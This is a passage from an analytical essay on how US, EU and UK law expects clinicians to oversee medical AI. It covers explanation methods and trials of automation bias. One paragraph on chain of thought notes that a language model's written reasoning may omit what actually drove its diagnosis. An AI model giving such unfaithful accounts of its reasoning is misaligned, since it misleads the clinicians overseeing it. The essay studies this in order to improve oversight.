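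The company could try to fill the gaps by listing the inputs, describing the data and showing that blood pressure and smoking contributed most to this patient's score. The FDA does not require the network's code or its fitted values, and it accepts that exempt software may be complex or proprietary, so an opaque model might qualify. However, Covington notes that the guidance does not explain how AI products can meet the criteria. Much depends on whether a list of influential variables gives a doctor anything she can check.

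### What follows when software is a device

A score that fails a criterion is still allowed, but the company must follow the rules for medical devices, which depend on risk. For many moderate-risk products, the company must show the FDA that the software is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. A new kind of product needs a different application, and the highest-risk devices need full approval.

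None of these routes includes a general rule that a clinician must understand or approve each output. The human role depends on the use the FDA authorises. A company may have to market one program as an aid to a radiologist who reads the images herself, while another may be allowed to work alone, as the diabetic eye-disease program IDx-DR was in 2018. The FDA generally does not regulate how doctors practise, so it does not supervise whether a radiologist reads the images before looking at the software's marks.

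American law thus places its strictest reviewability requirement on the software it regulates least. Exempt software must let clinicians check its recommendations, although the FDA does not examine it before sale. The maker of an opaque device must submit evidence about the product but may not have to make individual outputs checkable. This trade-off is defensible because aggregate results can reveal errors that are hidden in single cases. However, it protects patients less well if the evidence depends on a careful human reader whom the hospital does not provide.

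The rules for language models are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper organises risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

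### State laws on insurers' denials

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Many now use software in these reviews, and a wrong denial can delay or prevent care. State legislatures have responded by requiring that a human make the decision.

*California SB 1120* (2024) is the most detailed of the early laws. It provides that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide medical necessity, "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An insurer that denies care must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

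The law gives the insurer at most five business days in ordinary cases and 72 hours in urgent ones. It sets no minimum time for the reviewer to spend on a case. It requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically, but it does not require a similar check on whether the professionals notice its mistakes.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) never mentions AI. Before an insurer denies a claim or a request for advance approval as medically unnecessary, its medical director must "individually review the denial" and "exercise independent medical judgment". The director cannot base the denial "solely" on what another person or program recommends. An earlier version, which the Arizona House of Representatives summarised, would have prohibited insurers from using AI to deny care. The final wording restricts AI less, but it also covers a director who copies a nurse's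 or contractor's recommendation.

The word "individually" should rule out signing denials in batches, as doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly did. But a director could still open each file for a few seconds and agree with the software. A ban on relying "solely" on a recommendation also sets no minimum for how much other evidence she must weigh, so one glance at the patient's record might be enough.

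More states followed in 2026. The table draws on the Colorado General Assembly's text, the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) and Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

| State | What the human must do | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California | Decide, after "reviewing and considering" the recommendation, history and circumstances | 1 January 2025 |
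| Washington | Evaluate the clinical issues by reviewing the same three kinds of information | 11 June 2026 |
| Arizona | "Individually review" each denial and use independent judgment | 1 July 2026 |
| Iowa | Make any denial or downgrade; AI may not be the sole basis | 1 July 2026 |
| Minnesota | Review before an AI-based denial | 25 August 2026 |
| Alabama | Review before an AI-based denial | 1 October 2026 |
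| Colorado | Give "human review and approval of the denial" | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | Take part, as a clinical peer, in a review before any denial | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | Exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on another source | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has a related law, effective in 2028, on insurers that use software to reclassify a claim so that it pays less.

Most of these laws protect patients from wrongful denials and leave insurers free to automate approvals. Colorado's law expressly allows AI to assist with "expedited approvals". That makes sense if the main danger is patients going without care, but it means the human reviewer sees only the cases the software would deny.

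California and Washington come closest to prescribing a method of review, because they list what the reviewer must consider. Other provisions could help regulators investigate. Colorado requires a description of the reviewer's qualifications and of how the insurer keeps audit information. Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of their denials made with the help of AI. Neither would show how often a reviewer corrected a wrong recommendation. None of the laws in the table sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch.

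State insurance laws also do not cover everyone. RISE explain that Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans in the federal programme mainly for people over 65, are subject to federal rules instead. Since 2024, those rules have required plans to base decisions on each patient's circumstances and to have a clinician review denials. Federal officials declined to add further AI requirements in the rule for 2026.

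### State laws on clinicians' own use of AI

A second group of laws governs the treating clinician. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets a health practitioner use AI for diagnosis if she acts within the scope of her licence and no other law prohibits the use. She must also disclose her use of AI and review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the state medical board's standards for records.

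As introduced, the Texas bill would have required practitioners to review all information obtained through AI "to ensure the accuracy" of it. The final law omits that purpose and covers only records that AI created. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis on screen and then writes her own note may therefore have no AI-created record to review.

A newer California law, the State Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. Its April 2026 version required them to ensure that no specified clinical decision "is based solely on the output" of a decision-support system. A licensed professional would have to use "independent professional judgment" when reviewing and approving a decision based on such an output. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in autumn 2026, and California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January.

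He vetoed a companion proposal, AB 2575. The physician Azra Bihorac writes in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that the bill addressed how clinicians are protected when they override decision support and who is responsible when they do not. California therefore expects clinicians to use their own judgment but did not adopt the proposed protection for those who disagree with the software.

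Many other laws concern mental health. Manatt Health reports that new laws in Colorado and Maine prohibit therapists from letting AI generate treatment plans or recommendations without a licensed professional's review. Vermont requires professionals who use AI tools to review and approve any mental health services. All three laws took effect between June and August 2026. Illinois restricted AI in therapy in 2025.

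The most specific review duty that Manatt Health describes comes from a Texas rule for behaviour analysts, who treat problems such as self-injury, often in autistic children. An analyst must personally review AI-assisted treatment materials, verify that the information is accurate and evidence-based, and document this in the client's file. If the AI suggests a restrictive or punishment-based procedure, she must also consider less intrusive alternatives, weigh benefit against harm and record her reasons. The rule prescribes a method of review and creates a record that others can examine, but it sets no minimum review time and does not test whether analysts find errors.

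### Federal attempts to override the states

These state laws have so far survived a federal campaign against state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, and the Commerce Department to evaluate such laws by 11 March 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. According to Manatt Health, the Commerce Department had not published its evaluation by mid-2026.

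The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's general law on AI discrimination, and a federal court suspended enforcement in April. Colorado then replaced that law with a narrower one that exempts most health care providers and FDA-regulated devices. The lawsuit did not concern the state's separate rules for insurers or therapists. In June two members of Congress released a draft bill that would override state laws on developing AI models. The bill should not affect rules about who may deny a claim or approve a treatment plan, because those rules govern how models are used.

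### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. As before, the rules apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

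The Act makes it easier for organisations to take automated decisions using most personal data. They may do so if they inform the person, let her make representations, and allow her to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Health data remain under a stricter rule. A hospital that uses them for a significant, solely automated decision needs either the patient's explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis combined with reasons of substantial public interest.

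The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and it lets ministers specify cases that do or do not qualify. Building a risk score from a patient's record is likely to count as profiling, so a clinician who adds little to the score will have a weaker claim to meaningful involvement.

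The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, gives more detail in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which it wrote under the old law and put under review when the Act passed. Under the guidance, reviewers must take an active part, have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and consider other relevant factors. The regulator also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

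That warning gives a hospital a reason to collect evidence about its overseers. If a triage program is accurate, a nurse's high rate of agreement with it would not by itself count against her, but the hospital would need more than her signature to show that she had assessed the patients. The guidance does not specify how long she must take or how many errors she must catch.

Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 contain no equivalent of Article 14's human-oversight requirements. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the regulations, generally treats decision-support software as a device when it applies automated reasoning to a patient's data. Its guidance makes an exception, similar to the Cures Act criterion, for software that only provides information while the professional relies on their own knowledge.

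The MHRA has recognised that testing the software alone is not enough. In 2021 it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing ten advisory principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should focus on the performance of the "Human-AI team" when a person is involved. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

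## Whether explanations let clinicians understand an opaque model

European and American law both expect clinicians to understand something about the software they oversee. A clinician might understand how a model calculates an output from any input, how well it performs and on which patients, or why it gave a particular output for a particular patient. These are separate kinds of knowledge. For example, a nurse could know how often a sepsis model misses cases but not why it did not flag a particular patient.

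None of the laws requires clinicians to know how a model computes its output. In Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the phrases "capacities and limitations" and "correctly interpret" mostly concern the model's performance. The American exemption for decision-support software requires more, because the "basis" for a recommendation most naturally means the reasons for the output in that patient's case. Britain's test of meaningful involvement does not specify what kind of understanding is needed, but a reviewer who must consider other relevant factors needs to know which ones the software has left out.

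When people cannot follow a model directly, developers usually try to supply the reasons for its output with a post-hoc explanation, generated by a separate procedure.

### How software produces an explanation

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Suppose a neural network gives a chest X-ray a score for pneumonia. In the simplest method, the software calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels with the largest effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The most common method was Grad-CAM, which highlights larger patches instead of single pixels. The network's last image-processing layer contains a set of coarse grids, each of which responds to some visual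 pattern. The software calculates how strongly the score depends on each grid, weights the grids accordingly, adds them together and stretches the result over the X-ray in colour.

A heat map shows where in an image the network found something, but not what it found. A bright patch over the left lung could mean that the network had detected fluid, a scar or a stray cable. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* gives the example of a dog photograph whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models, which had learned nothing that an explanation could show.

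For models that use a patient's record, the usual explanation is a list of how much each item contributed to the score. SHAP, a popular method, divides the difference between the patient's score and the average score among these items. Suppose a heart-risk model uses only blood pressure and smoking, and gives a woman a score of 18% when the average is 10%. The software starts from the average and reveals her values one at a time, in every possible order. If it reveals blood pressure first, the prediction rises from 10% to 14%, and smoking then takes it to 18%. If it reveals smoking first, the prediction rises to 12%, and blood pressure adds the other six points. Blood pressure adds four points in one order and six in the other, so SHAP reports the average of five points for blood pressure and the remaining three for smoking.

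The contributions add up exactly, but the list does not show that, in this model, high blood pressure matters more in smokers. It is also not evidence that treating her blood pressure would lower her risk by five points, because the model has learned only which facts tend to occur together. With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so the software often has to estimate the contributions.

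Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula that roughly reproduces the model's results for inputs close to the original, and presents the formula's weights as the explanation. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes how Shad and colleagues used LIME on three neural networks that graded Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Each network was more than 82% accurate, but LIME highlighted partly different brain areas for each. A neurologist looking at the highlighted scans could not tell whether the networks relied on different areas or LIME had approximated some of them badly.

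An explanation can predict a model's outputs well but be wrong about what produced them. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a second model built to explain the first could imitate it fairly accurately by using race, which the first model does not use.

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given the text so far. If it gives a diagnosis first and then explains it, the explanation is written to fit that diagnosis. Users can instead ask for a "chain of thought", in which the model writes out steps before answering. The steps become part of the text it uses to produce the diagnosis, so they can change the answer and often improve it. But the calculations behind each word remain hidden,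 and the written steps may leave out whatever determined the diagnosis. For example, the model might favour a diagnosis because the case is worded like a textbook question, yet write a sensible explanation based on potassium levels.

### Biased models with accurate heat maps

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether heat maps help clinicians notice a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, viewed their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The clinicians assessed two patients without a model and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the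 researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The researchers estimated that heat maps improved accuracy with the biased models by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a modest benefit remains possible. But even a benefit at the top of that range would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

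These heat maps described the model accurately. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. For a patient who did not have pneumonia, the map highlighted bones, whose density is a sign of age, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. More faithful heat maps would not solve this problem, because these clinicians were already shown that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image and did not treat that as a warning.

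### Later trials with medical images

Research on explanations has grown quickly since then, but much of it relies on clinicians' opinions of them. Ud Din and colleagues found a positive effect in 25 of the 33 studies that measured understanding, usually based on clinicians' ratings of how clear the explanations were. Trust rose in 24 of 33. Clarity ratings are poor evidence of understanding. When one study tested 27 ophthalmologists on what explanations meant, they often understood less than they thought.

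Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. One of the studies that found harm reported that clinicians complied with the model 86% of the time, even on cases it had misclassified. The median study had only ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 of the 51 as having a high risk of bias.

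The review counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, but this figure overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes comparisons with no AI at all. In one such study, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heat maps. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the heat maps was not statistically significant. Of the changes of mind that the explanations prompted, 31% were wrong. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions. The reviewers discuss this experiment separately because its explanations were designed by hand. In an emergency department that used heat maps during routine work, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses in response to the AI.

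Averages can also hide large differences between clinicians. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their model compares parts of an image with parts of images from its training data, and it explains an estimate by showing the matches. The clinicians were wrong by 23.5 days on average when working alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. The last improvement was not significant, which is unsurprising with only ten participants. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than without, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. Explanations slightly increased the clinicians' confidence. The model alone was wrong by 9.4 days,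 so most of the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had used its estimates unchanged.

Explanations have sometimes helped people reject errors. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate using AI with heat maps than using the same kind of AI without explanations. The radiologists with heat maps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Strong and colleagues describe a study with a similar result for clinical recommendations, although they also found that highly reassuring explanations sometimes went along with over-reliance. Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations that show similar past cases more promising than heat maps, perhaps because the clinician has to compare the cases herself. In one study of 16 readers, such examples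 raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. These studies are few and mostly small.

Performance figures may help users as much as explanations do. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment in which 121 participants used an AI model to diagnose throat infections. One group saw the model's performance characteristics, another saw how much each feature contributed, and the third saw examples. Each group identified between 60% and 62% of infected patients, compared with 10% when participants used a conventional scoring rule.

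### Explanations in words

Written explanations should be easier to check than heat maps, because they contain claims that a physician can compare with what she knows. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a chain of thought. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

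Part of this advantage arose because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out a chain of thought and in 75% when it gave the diagnosis alone. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the chain of thought, although it still showed an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for correctness. They conclude that the explanations helped radiologists identify and correct errors, but their figures give little support for this. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the chain of thought 30.4% of the time and the standard output 30.6% of the time. With the list of five diagnoses, they adopted the wrong first choice in 80% of such cases, even though listing alternatives is supposed to keep doctors from settling on one too early.

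The layout of a written explanation may matter less than its content. In a simulation reported in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners the same kind of lung diagnoses, with reasons laid out as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format affected how long the practitioners took and how much they trusted the system, but not how often they were right. Their accuracy was above 95% even when the system was less reliable, so no format could have improved it much.

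Citations are another way to let clinicians check a written answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, repeats the search if it has found too little, and then answers with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After seeing the system's answer and judging whether each source supported it, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

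The citations contained useful information. The system was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most reviewing physicians found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. Physicians who started with a wrong answer adopted a correct one from the system 76.9% of the time if they saw support for it and 34.0% of the time if they did not. But apparent support also misled physicians when the system was wrong. Those who were right at first kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it.

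Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random. A physician who was already unsure may have been more likely to see support in an ambiguous passage. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations, so it does not show how much the citations contributed. But every participant had to check the sources, and the results show that this requirement is not a reliable safeguard.

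### Whether medicine needs explanations

Rudin would replace opaque models instead of explaining them. She argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow the actual calculation. She thinks these models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or a laboratory value. In her main example, from criminal justice, three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial model that uses more than 130 factors.

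Her argument about missing information bears most directly on oversight. The COMPAS score leaves out how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust the score properly. A doctor who learns that her patient's father died of a heart attack at 45 has the same problem if she can't tell whether the heart score already includes family history. A printed table of points would show her, but with an opaque score she might count family history twice or not at all.

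The argument is harder to apply to images, where Rudin accepts that interpretability is much more difficult to define. Rudin suggests that models for complex domains could compare new cases with past ones. Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound model works roughly this way, because the comparison it displays is part of its calculation. It still gave clinicians no significant extra benefit, so a model can be more interpretable by construction without making its users much better at judging its outputs.

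The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors can rely on a result without knowing how it comes about. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong. London wants regulators to limit each model to tasks on which it has proved accurate, and wants prospective trials to compare it with existing care. He warns that a blanket preference for simpler models could lead to deaths. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against this charge of "lethal prejudice".

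One reply to London is that an accurate model does no good if clinicians ignore it. Hildt describes software in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls, recognising cardiac arrests faster than dispatchers did and missing fewer. In a randomised trial, its alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised. Dispatchers may have disregarded the alerts because they came without explanations, but nobody has investigated this, and the many false alarms could also explain their reluctance.

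London's comparison with drugs is also less helpful for oversight than for deciding whether to adopt a model. An overseer has to decide which of a model's outputs to reject, whereas a doctor who prescribes lithium does not have to pick out the tablets that will fail. Trial results can justify using a model in a clinic even if they don't help the overseer make that decision.

A model can also pass accuracy tests and still be dangerous in use. London discusses a neural network that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. This was true of past patients because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. Using the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. London answers that hospitals should validate a model for the specific decision it will inform. That is right, but someone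 must first notice that the prediction and the decision do not match. The researchers in this case preferred a transparent model because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and correct it.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam also put testing first, but they object to explanations of individual cases, which they believe give false reassurance. Hatherley and colleagues recount their argument that explaining how a model reached an output does not show that the output is true. A heat map centred on the lung looks sensible whether or not the patient has pneumonia. In a passage that Nicolson and colleagues quote, Ghassemi and her co-authors recommend "rigorous internal and external validation" instead.

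Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without copying the model. Scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false, and people trust experts whose stated reasons do not match how they reached their judgments. In an experiment by Wang and Yin, post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if the input changed. Hatherley and colleagues count this as a degree of understanding and suggest combining such explanations with information about the model's reliability and development.

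This reply refutes the claim that post-hoc explanations cannot help, but their value still has to be shown for each method and task. For heat maps, the evidence mostly supports Ghassemi and her co-authors. Senoner's experiment is an exception, but Jabbour's trial and the other larger studies found that heat maps gave little or no protection against wrong outputs.

### What an overseer can know about an opaque model

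A clinician can understand an opaque model's performance well. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists questions she can ask without looking inside the model, including whether researchers studied patients like hers, how they defined the outcome the model predicts, and what happens when it is wrong. The question about outcomes might have exposed the asthma problem, since "died after the usual treatment" is a different outcome from "would have died without it". The European requirements to understand a model's capacities and limitations and to interpret its output correctly can therefore be met, provided that someone has done the studies and the clinician has the results when she needs them.

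The American requirement that a clinician be able to review the basis of a recommendation is harder to meet. A list of influential variables can help her notice that someone typed her patient's blood pressure incorrectly, or that the model never received a fact she considers important. But she cannot confirm from the list that the model weighed the variables sensibly, or even that it used them as the list implies.

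A clinician can check a language model's argument for a diagnosis against the patient's record and the medical literature to learn whether the diagnosis has good support. This matters more to the patient than how the model reached the diagnosis. But a clinician who does this is close to making the diagnosis herself, and the physicians in Chanda's study were often misled even with the sources in front of them.

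A radiologist who knows that a model is right about 90% of similar patients still does not know whether it is right about this one, and better documentation cannot change that. To find out, she needs evidence that does not come from the model, such as her own reading of the scan, and enough confidence in that evidence to disagree with the model.

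## How often clinicians accept wrong outputs

Researchers deliberately show clinicians wrong outputs to test whether they can disagree with a model when they should. A clinician might have made the same mistake alone, so the more informative experiments also record what clinicians decide without the model, or what similar clinicians decide when its advice is correct.

### Mammograms with planted errors

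Sánchez describes the best-known experiment, from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would look credible, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

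When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and the very experienced 45.5%. The right and wrong suggestions were attached to different mammograms, so the study does not show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 with wrong suggestions on their own. But difficulty alone could explain a drop this large only if those 12 were extraordinarily hard to read.

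Dratsch's experiment mostly concerns commission errors. For omission errors, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study had few readers and deliberately included many AI errors, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the result suggests that an unmarked image can mislead a radiologist as much as a wrong mark can.

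### Physicians trained to use AI

Clinicians who have learned how AI fails may be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and left the other half's unaltered.

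Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

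Participants did not have to look at the recommendations, but about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on those who looked was therefore probably larger than the difference between the group averages.

### Knee scans with the AI's confidence on display

The researchers in both of these experiments wrote the errors themselves. *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) instead used a working model that made its own mistakes. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 knee MRI scans for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament. They read each scan once with the model and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart.

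Wang and colleagues took more precautions than most hospitals would. The screen showed the model's diagnosis, a colour indicating how certain it was, and a confidence figure equal to the model's accuracy on similar outputs in earlier tests. Before starting, the clinicians learned how well the model had performed and saw examples of its correct and incorrect diagnoses. The researchers also told them not to rely on it completely, particularly when confidence was low.

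With the model's help, clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. In 833 of 8,000 decisions, a clinician who was wrong without the model was right with it, after it gave the correct diagnosis. In another 132, a clinician who was right without the model was wrong with it, after it gave an incorrect diagnosis. These 132 decisions made up 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with the model's help.

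Wang and colleagues attribute all 132 to automation bias, which probably overstates its effect, because people who read a difficult scan twice sometimes change their minds for other reasons. In about 64 decisions, clinicians were wrong without the model and right with it, even though its diagnosis was incorrect. On the scans that the model got wrong, clinicians' accuracy was 77% without it and 67% with it, counting changes in both directions.

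The precautions did not prevent clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. When the screen showed the model's confidence as only 25%, its output misled clinicians more often than it corrected them.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Clinicians can also ignore advice that they should take. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through the German dermatologists' professional association. Each dermatologist rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's rating of each lesion and could change their own. The researchers told participants that the AI was 80% accurate and had it give wrong ratings for five randomly chosen lesions.

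The AI's advice had little effect on the dermatologists' accuracy, which was about 64% before they saw it and 65% afterwards. They would have been right 79% of the time if they had always copied the AI. Dermatologists who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one in 10% of cases, and those who started with a right answer gave it up in 14% of cases when the AI was wrong. They avoided most of the bad advice because they disregarded most advice that contradicted them.

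Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to take its advice, both when it was correct and when it was wrong.

The scoring may exaggerate how often the dermatologists rejected correct advice, because Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the slider as wrong. A dermatologist could move some way toward the correct advice and still appear to have rejected it. In an older survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, dermatologists who had made a wrong diagnosis switched to the AI's correct one 46% of the time, so the low figure from 2025 does not apply to dermatologists in general.

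### Nurses who accepted advice they trusted less

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) compared clinicians' stated trust in AI advice with whether they accepted it. Fifty-nine registered nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short fictional cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. They then learned whether it was right, and won or lost ten points.

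Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half. They rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, or 16%, including 26 cases in which time ran out before the participant answered. Their trust ratings were about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, after adjustment for other factors.

The participants therefore had some sense of which advice was worse but often accepted it anyway, so their stated trust poorly predicted how often they followed the AI's mistakes. The results are averages and do not prove that any particular nurse noticed an error and accepted it. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that people may accept a doubtful recommendation because it sounds plausible, saves effort or is hard to check.

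### Dangerous doses in intensive care

Clinicians did much better in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward in London with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six simulated patients with sepsis. For each one, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommended doses and could revise their decision. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, using extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in the drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

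Physicians also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe figure rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then used a script to argue for the AI's recommendation, and persuaded physicians to change their dose only 5% of the time.

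Other measurements are less reassuring. Festor and colleagues calculated how far each physician's dose moved toward the AI's, as a share of the gap between the two, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician could therefore refuse to let a machine give an unsafe dose and still shift her own prescription toward it. The 19 physicians with eye-tracking data looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look back more at the chart or the monitor.

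The physicians refused 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable disagreements, because nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient with sepsis.

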